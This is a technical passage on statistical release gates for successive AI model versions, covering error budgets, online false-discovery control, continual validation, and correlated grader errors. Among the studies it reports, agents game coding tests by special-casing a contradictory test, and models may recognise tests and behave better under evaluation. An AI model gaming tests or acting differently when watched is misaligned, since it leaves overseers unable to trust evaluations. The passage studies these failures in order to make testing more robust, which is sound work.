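The developer can recover part of the budget without weakening the guarantee. Fischer and colleagues describe rules under which a test uses up its share only if it fails to reject its hypothesis. In a release gate, the hypothesis is that the candidate violates the requirement, so the developer gets a version's share back only if it releases that version.

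A released version's share of the budget can be reused for later versions. If the released version was good, it could never have been a false release, so it needed no share. If it was bad, the false release that the budget was meant to prevent has already happened, and saving the share would not undo it. Until the first false release, the shares of all the bad versions tested therefore add up to at most δ.

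Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) report in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that this brings only a minor improvement in practice, except in extreme cases. In most statistical applications few hypotheses are rejected, so few shares come back. A developer whose candidates are mostly sound would get most of its shares back. It could give each test a sixth of the 5% budget, or 0.83%, and the budget would last until the sixth hold. A test of about 14,900 trials with six failures allowed would keep to that share and have a 97% chance of passing the 1-in-5,000 version, so a year with six false holds would be very unlikely.

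Refunds give a weaker guarantee than fixed shares. Both keep the chance of any false release within 5%, but fixed shares also keep the *expected number* of false releases to at most 0.05, because the union bound limits the sum of the individual false-release probabilities, which equals that expected number. With refunds, a developer that has unknowingly released one bad version continues testing at a lenient significance level and may release several more.

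Fischer and colleagues also develop rules that recover budget from other tests, such as those where the evidence against the hypothesis is very weak. Those rules need independent test results, so they lose the union bound's main advantage.

### Limiting the share of bad releases

A developer might accept occasional bad releases as long as they remain a small fraction of the total. Statisticians call this controlling the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected value of *V*/max(*R*, 1), where *R* is the number of versions released so far and *V* is the number of those that are bad. It is called *online* false discovery control when the tests arrive one after another and each needs an immediate decision.

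If all candidates are bad, every release is bad, so limiting the expected share of bad releases to 5% also limits the chance of any bad release to 5%. As good releases accumulate, the limit on the share becomes the looser of the two. With 20 good releases, it allows about one bad one.

Foster and Stine introduced the first online method, *alpha-investing*, in 2008. The developer starts with a budget *W*₀, called alpha-wealth, and stakes an amount φ_*t* of it on each candidate. Robertson and colleagues give the rule as

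$$\alpha_t=\frac{\phi_t}{1+\phi_t},\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\phi_t+R_t\,(\phi_t+\alpha)$$

Here *α_t* is the chance that a bad candidate passes, and *R_t* is 1 for a release and 0 for a hold. A hold subtracts the stake from the wealth, while a release returns the stake and adds α. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) contrasts this with dividing a fixed budget, where the wealth can only fall.

Suppose α and the starting wealth are both 5%, and the developer always stakes half of its current wealth. The table gives the next zero-failure test after each of several possible histories.

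| History | Wealth | Chance that a bad candidate passes | Trials needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First version | 5% | 2.4% | 3,710 |
| One release | 10% | 4.8% | 3,040 |
| Ten releases in a row | 55% | 22% | 1,530 |
| One hold | 2.5% | 1.2% | 4,390 |
| Five holds in a row | 0.16% | 0.08% | 7,150 |
| Eight holds in a row | 0.02% | 0.01% | 9,230 |

The last row shows how the budget can run out. If the developer can run only 9,150 trials per version, the next candidate cannot pass even with no failures. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this *alpha-death* in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017). A developer with more computing power can get out of it by running more trials, which most scientists with a fixed dataset cannot do.

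The third row has the opposite problem, which Ramdas and colleagues call *piggybacking*. Ten successful releases raise a bad candidate's chance of passing to 22%. If the developer then adopts a new training method that produces many bad versions, several could pass before the wealth runs down. Users would get these bad versions one after another, even though the long-run share would still be within its limit.

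Ramdas and colleagues propose a discount factor that reduces the weight of older decisions, so that wealth earned from last year's releases fades. After alpha-death, they let the developer either pause testing until old decisions carry little weight and then restart, or reset the process every quarter or year. With a yearly reset, the guarantee covers only one year at a time.

### What a short series can gain

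These methods were designed for much longer series of tests than a model developer would run. Robertson and colleagues describe testing fewer than 1,000 hypotheses as challenging. A developer that tests 26 versions a year would need about 38 years to reach 1,000.

They give one example of each kind. In a database on the effects of switching off mouse genes, with 172,328 tests, dividing a fixed budget among the tests produced 795 findings, while LORD++ produced 8,517. LORD++ is a later relative of alpha-investing that spreads the reward from each discovery over future tests. In a prostate cancer trial with seven treatment comparisons, dividing the budget produced one finding and LORD++ produced none.

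A release gate could still do better than the cancer trial, because most of its candidates may be good enough to pass. Suppose LORD++ starts with half of a 5% limit and spreads its wealth in proportion to 1/*r*². The 26th version then needs about 3,020 trials after 25 straight releases, or about 10,700 after 25 straight holds, compared with 10,000 under the endless split.

The guarantee depends on how the tests are related. For LORD++ to limit the false discovery rate itself, Robertson and colleagues require the results for bad versions to be independent. If each test is only known to keep its error rate given the earlier decisions, which is a weaker condition, they can limit only the *marginal* rate, which is the expected number of bad releases divided by the expected number of releases. Testing each frozen version on fresh conversations satisfies the weaker condition. One of the medical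 approval policies limits a ratio similar to the marginal rate.

Both rates are averages over many hypothetical series, so the result in a single year may be much worse. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) therefore also presents procedures that limit the chance of a high share of false discoveries. According to Robertson and colleagues, these early procedures detect no more than a simple fixed budget does, but newer ones detect more.

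### When a share is the wrong limit

A limit on the share of bad releases lets good releases offset bad ones. That is reasonable if a bad version fails 1.2 times in 1,000 conversations instead of once, because users see somewhat more failures for two weeks and the next version may fix the problem.

Limiting the share of releases that are bad isn't reasonable if a single bad release could do irreversible damage, for example by giving many people working instructions for a weapon. A 5% limit allows one bad release for every nineteen harmless ones, but the harmless ones do nothing to reduce that damage. The limit also permits more bad releases as the developer releases more versions. Over ten years and 260 releases, it would permit 13.

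Ramdas and colleagues allow *penalty weights*, which make some errors count more than others. A bad release with a weight of 100 counts a hundred times in the numerator of the share of false releases, but every release with that weight also counts a hundred times in the denominator. Good releases of equally dangerous versions therefore still dilute the bad one. For catastrophic failures, the developer needs to limit the chance of any false release, but it can limit the share of releases that are false for minor faults in the same version.

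### Continual validation

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues applied an error budget to AI agents that analyse data and keep changing, a method they call *continual validation*. Each agent studies a dataset and decides whether to reject a null hypothesis, such as "this new feature does not increase sales". Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *Type I error*. The agent may instead pass the decision to a person, which never counts as an error.

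Each version's error rate must not exceed a level α′ of 4.52%. This is the requirement, like the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. Sun and colleagues separately set δ, the probability that the gate passes any version above that level over its lifetime, at 0.5%.

Before the first update, they choose a set of *null scenarios*, each a recipe for simulating data in which the null hypothesis is true. They also choose a standard statistical analysis as a reference, with a known upper bound *b* on its error rate in each scenario. For update number *r*, the procedure is:

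1. Freeze the proposed version, including its model, instructions, tools and code.
2. Add scenarios if the version uses information that the existing ones do not vary.
3. Set the update's share of the budget to δ_*r* = 6(δ − δ₀)/(π²*r*²), and fix the number *m* of datasets per scenario. The amount δ₀, here 0.1%, covers possible errors in the reference bounds.
4. Simulate *m* new datasets in every scenario, and run the proposed version and the reference on the same datasets.
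5. Compute an upper confidence bound on the version's error rate in each scenario.
6. Deploy the version only if the bound is at most α′ in every scenario. Otherwise keep the current version. Either way, tell the proposer the result.

Step 5 uses the smaller of two bounds. The direct one depends only on how often the new version rejects. The paired one starts from the reference's known bound and adjusts it for the decisions that changed:

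$$B_{\text{pair}}=b+U(N^+)-L(N^-)$$

*N*⁺ counts the datasets on which only the new version rejects, and *N*⁻ counts those on which only the reference does. *U* and *L* are exact upper and lower confidence bounds on the corresponding probabilities. The three confidence bounds involved have error probabilities of δ_*r*/2, δ_*r*/4 and δ_*r*/4, which add up to δ_*r*.

The paired bound can greatly reduce the number of simulated datasets needed. If the reference has an error rate of 4% and the new version never rejects where the reference does not, the first update needs 1,414 datasets per scenario to pass. With the direct bound alone, a version with the same error rate needs 28,008 per scenario for a 90% chance of passing.

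### The lifetime guarantee

Sun and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that

$$P\big(\text{some version passes although its error rate exceeds }\alpha'\text{ in a tested scenario}\big)\;\le\;\delta_0+\sum_{r\ge1}\delta_r=\delta$$

The proof uses the union bound from the start of this section, with one extra step for the scenarios. A bad version exceeds α′ in at least one scenario, and it must pass that scenario's test to be released. That test wrongly passes it with probability at most δ_*r*, so δ_*r* does not have to be divided among the scenarios, however many there are.

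The theorem holds whether the updates come from an engineer, the agent itself or an adversary that has seen every earlier result, because each version is frozen before its test data exist. Updates that fail the test also use up their share of the allowed risk. If only deployed versions used up a share, a proposer could keep resubmitting at the same share until a bad version passed.

Each later decision also has a limited chance of error. The version in force has an error rate of at most α′ unless the gate has made a mistake, which happens with probability at most δ. The total chance of error is therefore at most α′ + (1 − α′)δ, which equals 5%. This bound holds for real data that match a tested scenario.

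A gate that rejects everything would satisfy the theorem too, so Sun and colleagues also prove that sufficiently good versions pass. If a version's error rate is at least γ below α′ in all *J* scenarios, it passes with probability at least 1 − ζ when

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8\alpha'}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\max\!\left(\frac{2}{\delta_r},\frac{J}{\zeta}\right)$$

The shrinking share appears only inside a logarithm, so the test stays manageable even at the thousandth update. The version that adds no rejections needs 4,050 datasets at that point, compared with 1,414 at the start. The margin γ matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of datasets. The formula is also conservative. It gives about 89,000 datasets for the version that needs 28,008 by exact calculation.

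### Two agents and five ways of deploying updates

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents. The first decides whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active substance to the body as the original. A Type I error here is falsely claiming that the drugs are equivalent. The second uses GrowthBook, an open-source platform for product experiments, to decide whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. In this case, a Type I error is launching a feature that does not increase the share of users who buy something.

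Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer of both agents. In each of ten rounds, it proposed one update, either a changed setting or a new decision rule written in Python. The researchers compared five deployment methods, with 20 runs each:

- **No validation** deploys every update that runs properly.
- **Static benchmark** tests every update on one stored set of simulated data, at a fixed 95% confidence level.
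- **Improvement test** deploys an update if it detects more true effects, without checking false ones.
- **Learn then Test** checks a fixed menu of settings once, before the first update, and never deploys anything else.
- **Continual validation** follows the procedure above.

The table shows how many runs ever deployed a version with an error rate above 5%, and the highest error rate of any deployed version. It also gives the final *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect, as a percentage of what an oracle achieved. The oracle knew each update's error rate and power almost exactly and deployed only valid improvements.

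| Method | Drug agent: runs above 5% | Highest error rate | Power | Product agent: runs above 5% | Highest error rate | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 129% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% | 107% |
| Static benchmark | 4 of 20 | 6.0% | 90% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 98% |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 134% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% | 255% |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 52% | 0 of 20 | 4.3% | 80% |
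| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 82% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 96% |

The methods that achieved more than 100% of the oracle's power did so by exceeding the error limit. Learn then Test stayed within the limit but could not use new decision rules.

In one run, the developer proposed checking a product experiment every day and launching at the first good result. The proposal failed continual validation, with an upper bound of 17% on its error rate. A few rounds later, the developer wrote a rule that required extremely strong evidence to launch before day 14 and ordinary evidence on day 14. That rule passed with a bound of 4.16%.

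The gate seldom refused valid updates. It refused 81 of 198 updates for the drug agent, of which 62 were above α′ and the other 19 were too close to α′ to classify. It refused 30 of 200 for the product agent, of which 28 were above α′. Reducing the simulation from 500,000 to 100,000 datasets per scenario lowered power for the drug agent from 82% to 74% of the oracle's.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the error budget than for the rest of the method. Twenty runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14% of runs, so the 0.5% limit depends on the proof. Ten rounds are also too few for a fixed confidence level to add much to the overall risk of error. The static benchmark's failures occurred because its stored set lacked scenarios in which the original drug's level in the blood varies by about 30% between doses in the same person, which is where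 the regulatory limits change. Continual validation added those scenarios when an update began to use the measured variability. For the product agent, the stored set happened to contain the relevant scenarios, and the static benchmark kept slightly more power.

### From statistical decisions to harmful behaviour

Sun and colleagues state that a new field needs a simulator for situations in which rejecting the null hypothesis is wrong, and a complete decision rule. In their examples, the simulator determines the correct answer, so a program can count errors without judgement. If the simulator generates sales data with no improvement, every launch is an error.

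Some harmful behaviour can be tested in the same way. A developer could give an agent a task on an isolated computer, leave a password there that the agent has no permission to use, and check the log. Any use of the password is a failure by definition. Tests for forbidden payments or deleted backups would work equally well.

Bad medical advice and subtle deception are much harder to test for. A grader has to judge each reply, because no simulator can generate a conversation together with the correct verdict on a reply the model has not written yet. Any failures the grader misses count as good behaviour. The budget still adds up correctly, but it limits the chance of releasing a version whose *graded* failure rate is too high, and the true rate may be higher.

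Choosing scenarios is also harder for a chatbot than for a drug trial. A drug trial varies in a few known ways, such as the number of volunteers and how many drop out, but a list of situations in which a chatbot could do harm will always be incomplete. To show what can happen between the listed cases, Sun and colleagues wrote four updates that behaved normally at the tested numbers of volunteers but relaxed the analysis at some or all other numbers. In each of three runs, continual validation with fixed scenarios deployed all four updates, and error rates reached 9.8% at the untested numbers.

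When the validator also drew random scenarios after each freeze, it refused all twelve. It drew 113 in the first round, enough to guarantee with high probability that a deployed version exceeds α′ in at most 5% of the scenarios the distribution can produce. A 5% gap is large for harmful behaviour, and reducing it to 0.1% would require about 5,800 random scenarios in the first round, each with its own series of trials. The guarantee also doesn't cover scenarios outside the distribution. The random scenarios did not include volunteers dropping out because of their early results, and when this happened, error rates reached 6.5%.

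The running example avoids part of this problem because it limits the *average* failure rate over ordinary use, so each draw from real traffic is one trial and the developer does not need a list of scenarios. The error budget, the freeze and the fresh test data carry over directly, but the separate protection for each kind of situation does not.

Sun and colleagues also assume that a version cannot distinguish simulated studies from real ones. This is easy to accept for a fixed formula applied to a table of numbers, but not for language models that can detect tests. Dividing the budget differently does not correct for such detection.

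Finally, the experiments were cheap because they rarely ran the language model. The software limited the model to a fixed set of analyses, so the validator could test the decision rules directly. It simulated about 447 million drug studies per update in a median of 18 minutes on one graphics processor. The full agent took about five minutes and $1.50 per study, so 500,000 studies in a single scenario would have cost $750,000. Tests of open-ended behaviour can't use this shortcut, because the developer needs to test the model's own words. At the same price, the 10,000 trials for the 26th version in the running example would cost about $15,000. Repeating them in each of the 360 scenarios that the drug agent started with would cost $5.4 million.

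## Correlation between versions

Successive versions of a model tend to have the same faults, because a developer builds them from the same base model, data and training methods. Their test results also tend to contain the same errors, because the developer uses the same grader and similar prompts each time. A well-designed test remains valid when versions share faults, but repeated test errors can let the same fault through in every version.

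### Shared faults and shared test errors

Suppose versions 7 and 8 both fail in 2 of every 1,000 conversations because of the same flawed training data. The developer tests each version on its own random sample of 2,995 new conversations, allows no failures, and uses a grader that recognises every failure. Each version then has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing. The shared flaw does not make either test less reliable, because each result depends only on that version's failure rate and the conversations drawn for its test. Both versions therefore pass only about once in 160,000 attempts.

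If two versions share a fault that the grader cannot recognise, both pass, and so does every later version with the same fault. Testing on new conversations does not help. An error budget does not help either, because the calculation of each version's share assumes that the grader works.

### How faults pass from one version to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless fault through several releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The cause was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and it entered later training data through text the models had written. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered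 the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also showed the habit. OpenAI contrasts this fault with those that show up as a falling evaluation score.

One mistake can also affect several models. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' written reasoning during training, but it found that it had accidentally done so in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, two mini models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Its analyses showed no clear harm to its ability to monitor that reasoning.

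An update can leave most types of failure unchanged. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares an updated model with its base on 58 agent tasks, with three runs per model. The two models clearly differed in how often they repeated steps and in how many of their runs had no faults. Differences in the other types of failure were within the variation between runs of a single model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 349 models on the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Being from the same company added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

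### The effective number of versions

A developer may take a year of sound releases as evidence that its development process is sound. The formula for effective sample size, used earlier for families of test prompts, shows how much that record is worth. If every pair of versions has a correlation of 0.5, then 26 versions give only as much information about the process as 26/(1 + 25 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent ones. Ten years of releases would not help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 in this case. (Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the same formula to nine AI judges of the same items and gets 2.2.)

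A correlation of 0.5 is strong. Suppose 10% of versions turn out bad over all the data and methods the developer might use. If one version is bad, the chance that another is bad rises from 10% to 55%.

If the versions were independent, a process that produces sound versions 90% of the time would produce 26 in a row, a clean year, only 6.5% of the time. A clean year would then be good evidence that the process is better than that. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, a beta-binomial model gives a 67% chance of a clean year, so the developer would probably see one even if the process were no better.

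### Clusters of false releases

Suppose again that all 26 candidates in a year are bad and each has a 5% chance of passing. The expected number of false releases is 1.3, whether or not the results are correlated. If every pair of results has correlation *ρ*, the variance is

$$26\times0.05\times0.95\times(1+25\rho)$$

which is about 1.2 for independent results and 16.7 for a correlation of 0.5. The table uses the beta-binomial model for the correlated case.

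| | Independent results | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected false releases in a year | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 16.7 |
| Years with no false release | 26% | 82% |
| Average number in the remaining years | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Years in which at least half the candidates pass | almost none | 4% |

Correlation makes a false release less likely in any given year, but when one occurs, there are usually several. Most developers with such a gate would have no false releases in a year and conclude that the gate works well. The others would release a run of bad versions, and returning to the previous version might not remove the fault.

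This clustering and the larger variance require test errors that affect many versions together. Shared faults alone are not enough. If all 26 candidates had the same fault but the developer used a sound grader and fresh conversations, the results would still be independent and the variance would stay at 1.2. When errors are shared this way, the 5% is an average over tests that work properly and tests that pass almost every version.

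### Blind spots

If a grader overlooks 30% of failing replies at random, the developer can compensate with a larger sample. But no sample is large enough to compensate for a 30% chance that the grader cannot recognise a certain kind of fault at all.

Suppose five successive versions have a fault of that kind. If each test independently had a 30% chance of missing the fault, all five would miss it with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If the developer uses the same grader throughout, either every test can detect the fault or none can, so the probability that all five miss it is 30%, and it would still be 30% for all 26 versions in a year. Developers also build on versions that passed, so they are more likely to carry forward a fault the grader cannot detect.

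Prompts can cause the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests 18 models on groups of four similar prompts. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together produced 11 failures in 324 attempts. A developer that picked one prompt at random from this group and used it all year would have a 75% chance of missing the weakness in nearly every version. Drawing new prompts for each version would solve this problem but would not correct a grader's blind spot.

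The testing software can also fail. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that did not run and a log that recorded an action the agent never took. Both errors produced results that looked normal. Such an error affects every version the developer tests until someone notices it.

Replacing the grader helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, in one setup by reading each model's internal activity with a simple classifier. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If two graders each have a 30% chance of missing a fault and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability

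$$0.3^2+\rho\times0.3\times0.7$$

This is 17% for a correlation of 0.36 and 14% for 0.26, compared with 9% for independent graders. The correlations were measured on individual claims, so applying them to whole kinds of fault is only illustrative. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing model families. Two models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the shared error rate was slightly higher for models from different families.

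Some faults are hard for every grader. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares three AI graders from different makers on medical answers with and without an inserted error. For dosage errors, the graders preferred the original answer only 56%, 63% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wrong thresholds and failures to ask for more information were among the five hardest types of error for all three. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared 27 of the 43 errors that either made, an overlap of 63%, compared with 64% for two leading Qwen models.

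A developer that grades a new version of its model with an older one may also miss faults that the new version inherited. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models made the same mistake, so the grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

The developer cannot find such a blind spot by looking for disagreement among graders. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that scores from a group of graders cannot reveal an error that all the graders share without outside evidence or further assumptions. Human checks can supply that evidence, and so can tasks where a log shows whether the agent broke a rule.

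### Relaxed inspection and pooled results

ISO describes reduced and skip-lot inspection as an incentive for consistently good quality. A developer that adopted a skip-lot rule could release some versions untested after ten passes in a row. Whether those passes justify less testing depends on what the versions have in common.

If the tests are sound, 10% of versions are bad on average, and the correlation between versions is 0.5, then under the beta-binomial model, the next version after ten good ones has only a 0.9% chance of being bad. Correlation therefore strengthens the case for relaxed testing, as long as the next version comes from the same process. If a new training method removes the correlation, the chance returns to 10%.

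The passes are worth much less if the tests share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole series of versions has a certain fault and a 30% chance that the grader cannot see it. A version passes if it does not have the fault or if the grader is blind to it. After one pass, the chance that the series has the fault falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.3}{0.1\times0.3+0.9}=3.2\%$$

After ten passes, the probability that the fault is present is still 3.2%, because the other nine only repeat the first result. If each test missed the fault independently, ten passes would reduce that probability to less than one in a million. An inspection rule that counts passes gives the same result in both cases.

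Pooling results from several releases has a similar limitation. Suppose five versions each complete 2,995 conversations without a failure. Their 14,975 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.2 failures per 1,000 conversations, but that bound applies to the *average* of the five failure rates. If four of the versions never fail, the fifth could still fail once in 1,000 conversations, which is the upper bound from its own test. To claim the lower rate for the newest version, the developer has to assume that it resembles the others, and the pooled total provides no evidence for that.

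### Rule-breaking in 44 versions

In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave the same tasks to 44 versions from six model families, released between March 2025 and October 2026, to measure how much the versions resemble each other. In each task, an AI agent had to write a small program and was given five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. The agent could pass all five only by breaking the rules, for example by adding code that handled the faulty test as a special case. The honest response was to leave that test failing and tell the user about the conflict.

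Each version attempted 20 tasks under three levels of pressure. The agents cheated in 64% of the 2,640 attempts. The tasks were designed to tempt them to cheat, so this rate does not estimate cheating in ordinary use. In 99% of the attempts with cheating, the code also passed the four correct tests, so inability does not explain the cheating.

| Family | Average cheating rate before July 2026 | Average from July 2026 | Largest change between consecutive versions |
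|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 68% | 0% | 80% to 2% |
| GPT | 94% | 51% | 57% to 0% |
| Gemini | 86% | 67% | 67% to 13% |
| Qwen | 50% | 17% | 68% to 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 52% | 32% to 95% |
| Kimi | 85% | 93% | 83% to 95% |

Family accounted for 31% of the variation in the versions' cheating rates. Random grouping produced a value that high only 1.3% of the time. The evidence is weaker without seven versions reused from an earlier experiment. The figure then falls to 25%, and random grouping matched it 10% of the time. Each family also comes from a different company, so the study cannot separate the effect of a common lineage from other differences between companies.

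About 12% of the variation between individual attempts comes from differences between families, and 30% comes from differences between versions of one family. Dividing 12 by their sum, 42, gives a correlation of about 0.29 between versions of the same family. At that correlation, 26 versions would provide as much information as 3.2 independent ones. These estimates are rough because the data cover only six families.

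A version's cheating rate was a poor predictor of the next version's. Ozer and colleagues predicted the rates of 38 versions from their predecessors' rates and were off by 18 percentage points on average. Predictions from the mean of the other versions in the family were off by 24 points, and predictions from the overall mean by 28. The predecessor's advantage over the family mean could be due to chance. The rate fell by at least 30 points in five of the 38 updates and rose by at least 30 points in two.

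The longest run of versions with little cheating was the last four Claude versions. No family had a run of ten, so the study cannot show how well a skip-lot rule would have worked.

Cheating rates fell in several model families after July 2026. This could have two explanations, which the rates alone cannot distinguish. Developers may have changed their training at about the same time, which would be a shared change in the versions themselves. Or, as Ozer and colleagues note, newer models may have recognised the test and behaved better because of it, which would be a shared test error.

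The study also provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if the 60 attempts were independent, a version that never cheated in them could still have a true cheating rate of almost 5%, about 50 times the ceiling in the running example.

### Peer review by successive versions

A second study found large differences between versions in the share of papers they would accept. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review the same 24 ICLR submissions under the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% of the papers. The share was 46% for version 4.7 and 54% for 4.8, then dropped to 17% for version 5 and 12% for 5.5. The largest change was 71 points, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Between those two models, 17 papers moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Running the same model twice changed the verdict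 on at most five papers.

The changes also appeared on random samples of submissions. Acceptance fell from 62% to 10% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 on 183 papers, and from 68% to 15% between the two Gemini models on 60. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap between the Opus versions. Six of the eleven steps between consecutive generations lowered acceptance by 25 to 71 percentage points, but the other five changed it by at most 12.

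The versions agreed much more about which papers were stronger than about which to accept. On 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. When Guo let each version accept only its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their original ratings.

A score threshold chosen for one version can therefore be badly wrong for the next, even if both rank the papers similarly. This matters for any release gate that uses an AI model as the grader. If a new grader is stricter than the old one by as much as Opus 5.5 was stricter than Opus 4.6, good candidates will repeatedly fail. If it is more lenient and misses half of all serious failures, every later candidate at the ceiling has a 52% chance of passing the 9,150-trial plan, instead of 5%.

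### Changing the grader during a series

Keeping the same grader preserves its blind spots, but replacing it can change the standard for every later version. A newer grader also may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds no reliable improvement between successive MiniMax models used as judges.

A developer can check a new grader on a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends doing this before the new grader scores anything important, and distinguishes three outcomes:

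- If the new grader can no longer tell good replies from bad ones, the developer should not use it.
- If it ranks the replies in a different order, the developer should score the earlier results again.
- If only the general level of the scores has moved, the developer can adjust the threshold.

*Who Drifted* (2026) continuously mixes a set of labelled replies in with new ones. The labelled replies never change, so if their scores do, the grader must have changed. This lets the developer tell whether an apparent decline comes from the candidate or from the grader. The check covers only the kinds of fault in the labelled set, so the developer should add each new kind it discovers. It should also add conversations from real use that people have labelled without seeing the grader's verdict.

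### Whether versions count as separate evidence

Versions of a model can be so similar on one question that they don't count as separate evidence, yet differ so much on another that one version's results can't be used to estimate the next's. The goblin habit persisted across releases because the training data carried it, so five versions with that habit give little more evidence about the process that produced them than one version would. Claude's cheating rate fell from 80% to 2% between one version and the next, so a developer that used the earlier version's results to estimate the later version's rate would have been wrong by 78 percentage points.

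The same behaviour can persist in some situations and change in others. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked successive models from six families to choose between values such as safety and a user's freedom to decide. Between the oldest and newest model in each family, the share of choices that favoured the user's freedom fell by an average of 22 percentage points when little was at stake, but by less than one point when the stakes were high. The weight given to that freedom fell in five of the six families, so models from different companies mostly changed in the same direction.

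A single correlation for a whole series of versions would hide these differences, so the developer needs a separate estimate for each kind of failure. These estimates are easiest to get for common behaviours and harder for rare ones. In the running example, a version that fails once in 5,000 conversations produces about two failures in 9,150 trials, and one that fails once in 2,000 produces between four and five. Either version could easily produce either count by chance. Even after a year of 26 versions, the developer would have only a rough idea of how much the versions' true failure rates differ, which limits how far a predecessor's record can replace new trials.

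## Correlation between the checks in one gate

A release gate usually combines several checks, each with its own prompts, grader and pass mark. In an *r-of-k gate*, a candidate must pass at least *r* of the *k* checks. Many developers require a candidate to pass all of them, but a full set of passes is weaker evidence when the checks tend to make the same mistakes.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in 1 of 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 1 of 10 cases if they always fail together.

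### Pollanen's model

Pollanen models the cases between these extremes. Every candidate is either acceptable or unacceptable, and each check detects this imperfectly. The *miss rate* *p* is the probability that an unacceptable candidate passes a given check. The *false-alarm rate* η is the probability that an acceptable candidate fails one. Candidate *i* gets this score on check *j*:

$$S_{ij}=\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta_i+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

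θ and ε are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A candidate has the same θ on every check but a new ε on each one. For an unacceptable candidate, θ measures how hard its fault is for the whole set of checks to detect. The candidate passes a check if its score exceeds a threshold *c*, which differs between the two classes so that the error rates equal *p* and η.

The parameter ρ is the correlation between a candidate's scores on two checks. Suppose each check misses 30% of unacceptable candidates. An unacceptable candidate that has passed one check then passes the second with probability 30% if ρ = 0, 43% if ρ = 0.3 and 52% if ρ = 0.5. The correlation between the pass-or-fail results is lower than ρ (0.18 when ρ = 0.3 and 0.32 when ρ = 0.5), so a developer can't use it as ρ in the formula.

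For a given θ, the checks are independent, and a candidate of class *C* passes each with probability

$$\pi_C(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta-c_C}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging over θ, with normal density φ, gives the probability of clearing the gate:

$$G_C(r)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}P\big(\text{Bin}(k,\pi_C(\theta))\ge r\big)\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

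Let σ be this probability for an acceptable candidate and *q* for an unacceptable one. If there are Ω unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one, the share of cleared candidates that are acceptable is

$$\Pi=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+\Omega q}$$

Pollanen calls this share the *precision*. It is a ratio of expected numbers, so the share in any particular batch will vary.

### The cost of a stricter gate

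Pollanen proves that raising *r* always raises the precision if ρ is the same for both classes and acceptable candidates are more likely to pass each check. This is because each extra pass is more typical of an acceptable candidate. With independent checks, 30% misses and 5% false alarms, changing one failure to a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is acceptable by (0.95 × 0.7)/(0.05 × 0.3), or about 44. With 20 checks and ρ = 0.3, going from 19 passes to 20 multiplies those odds by only about 7.

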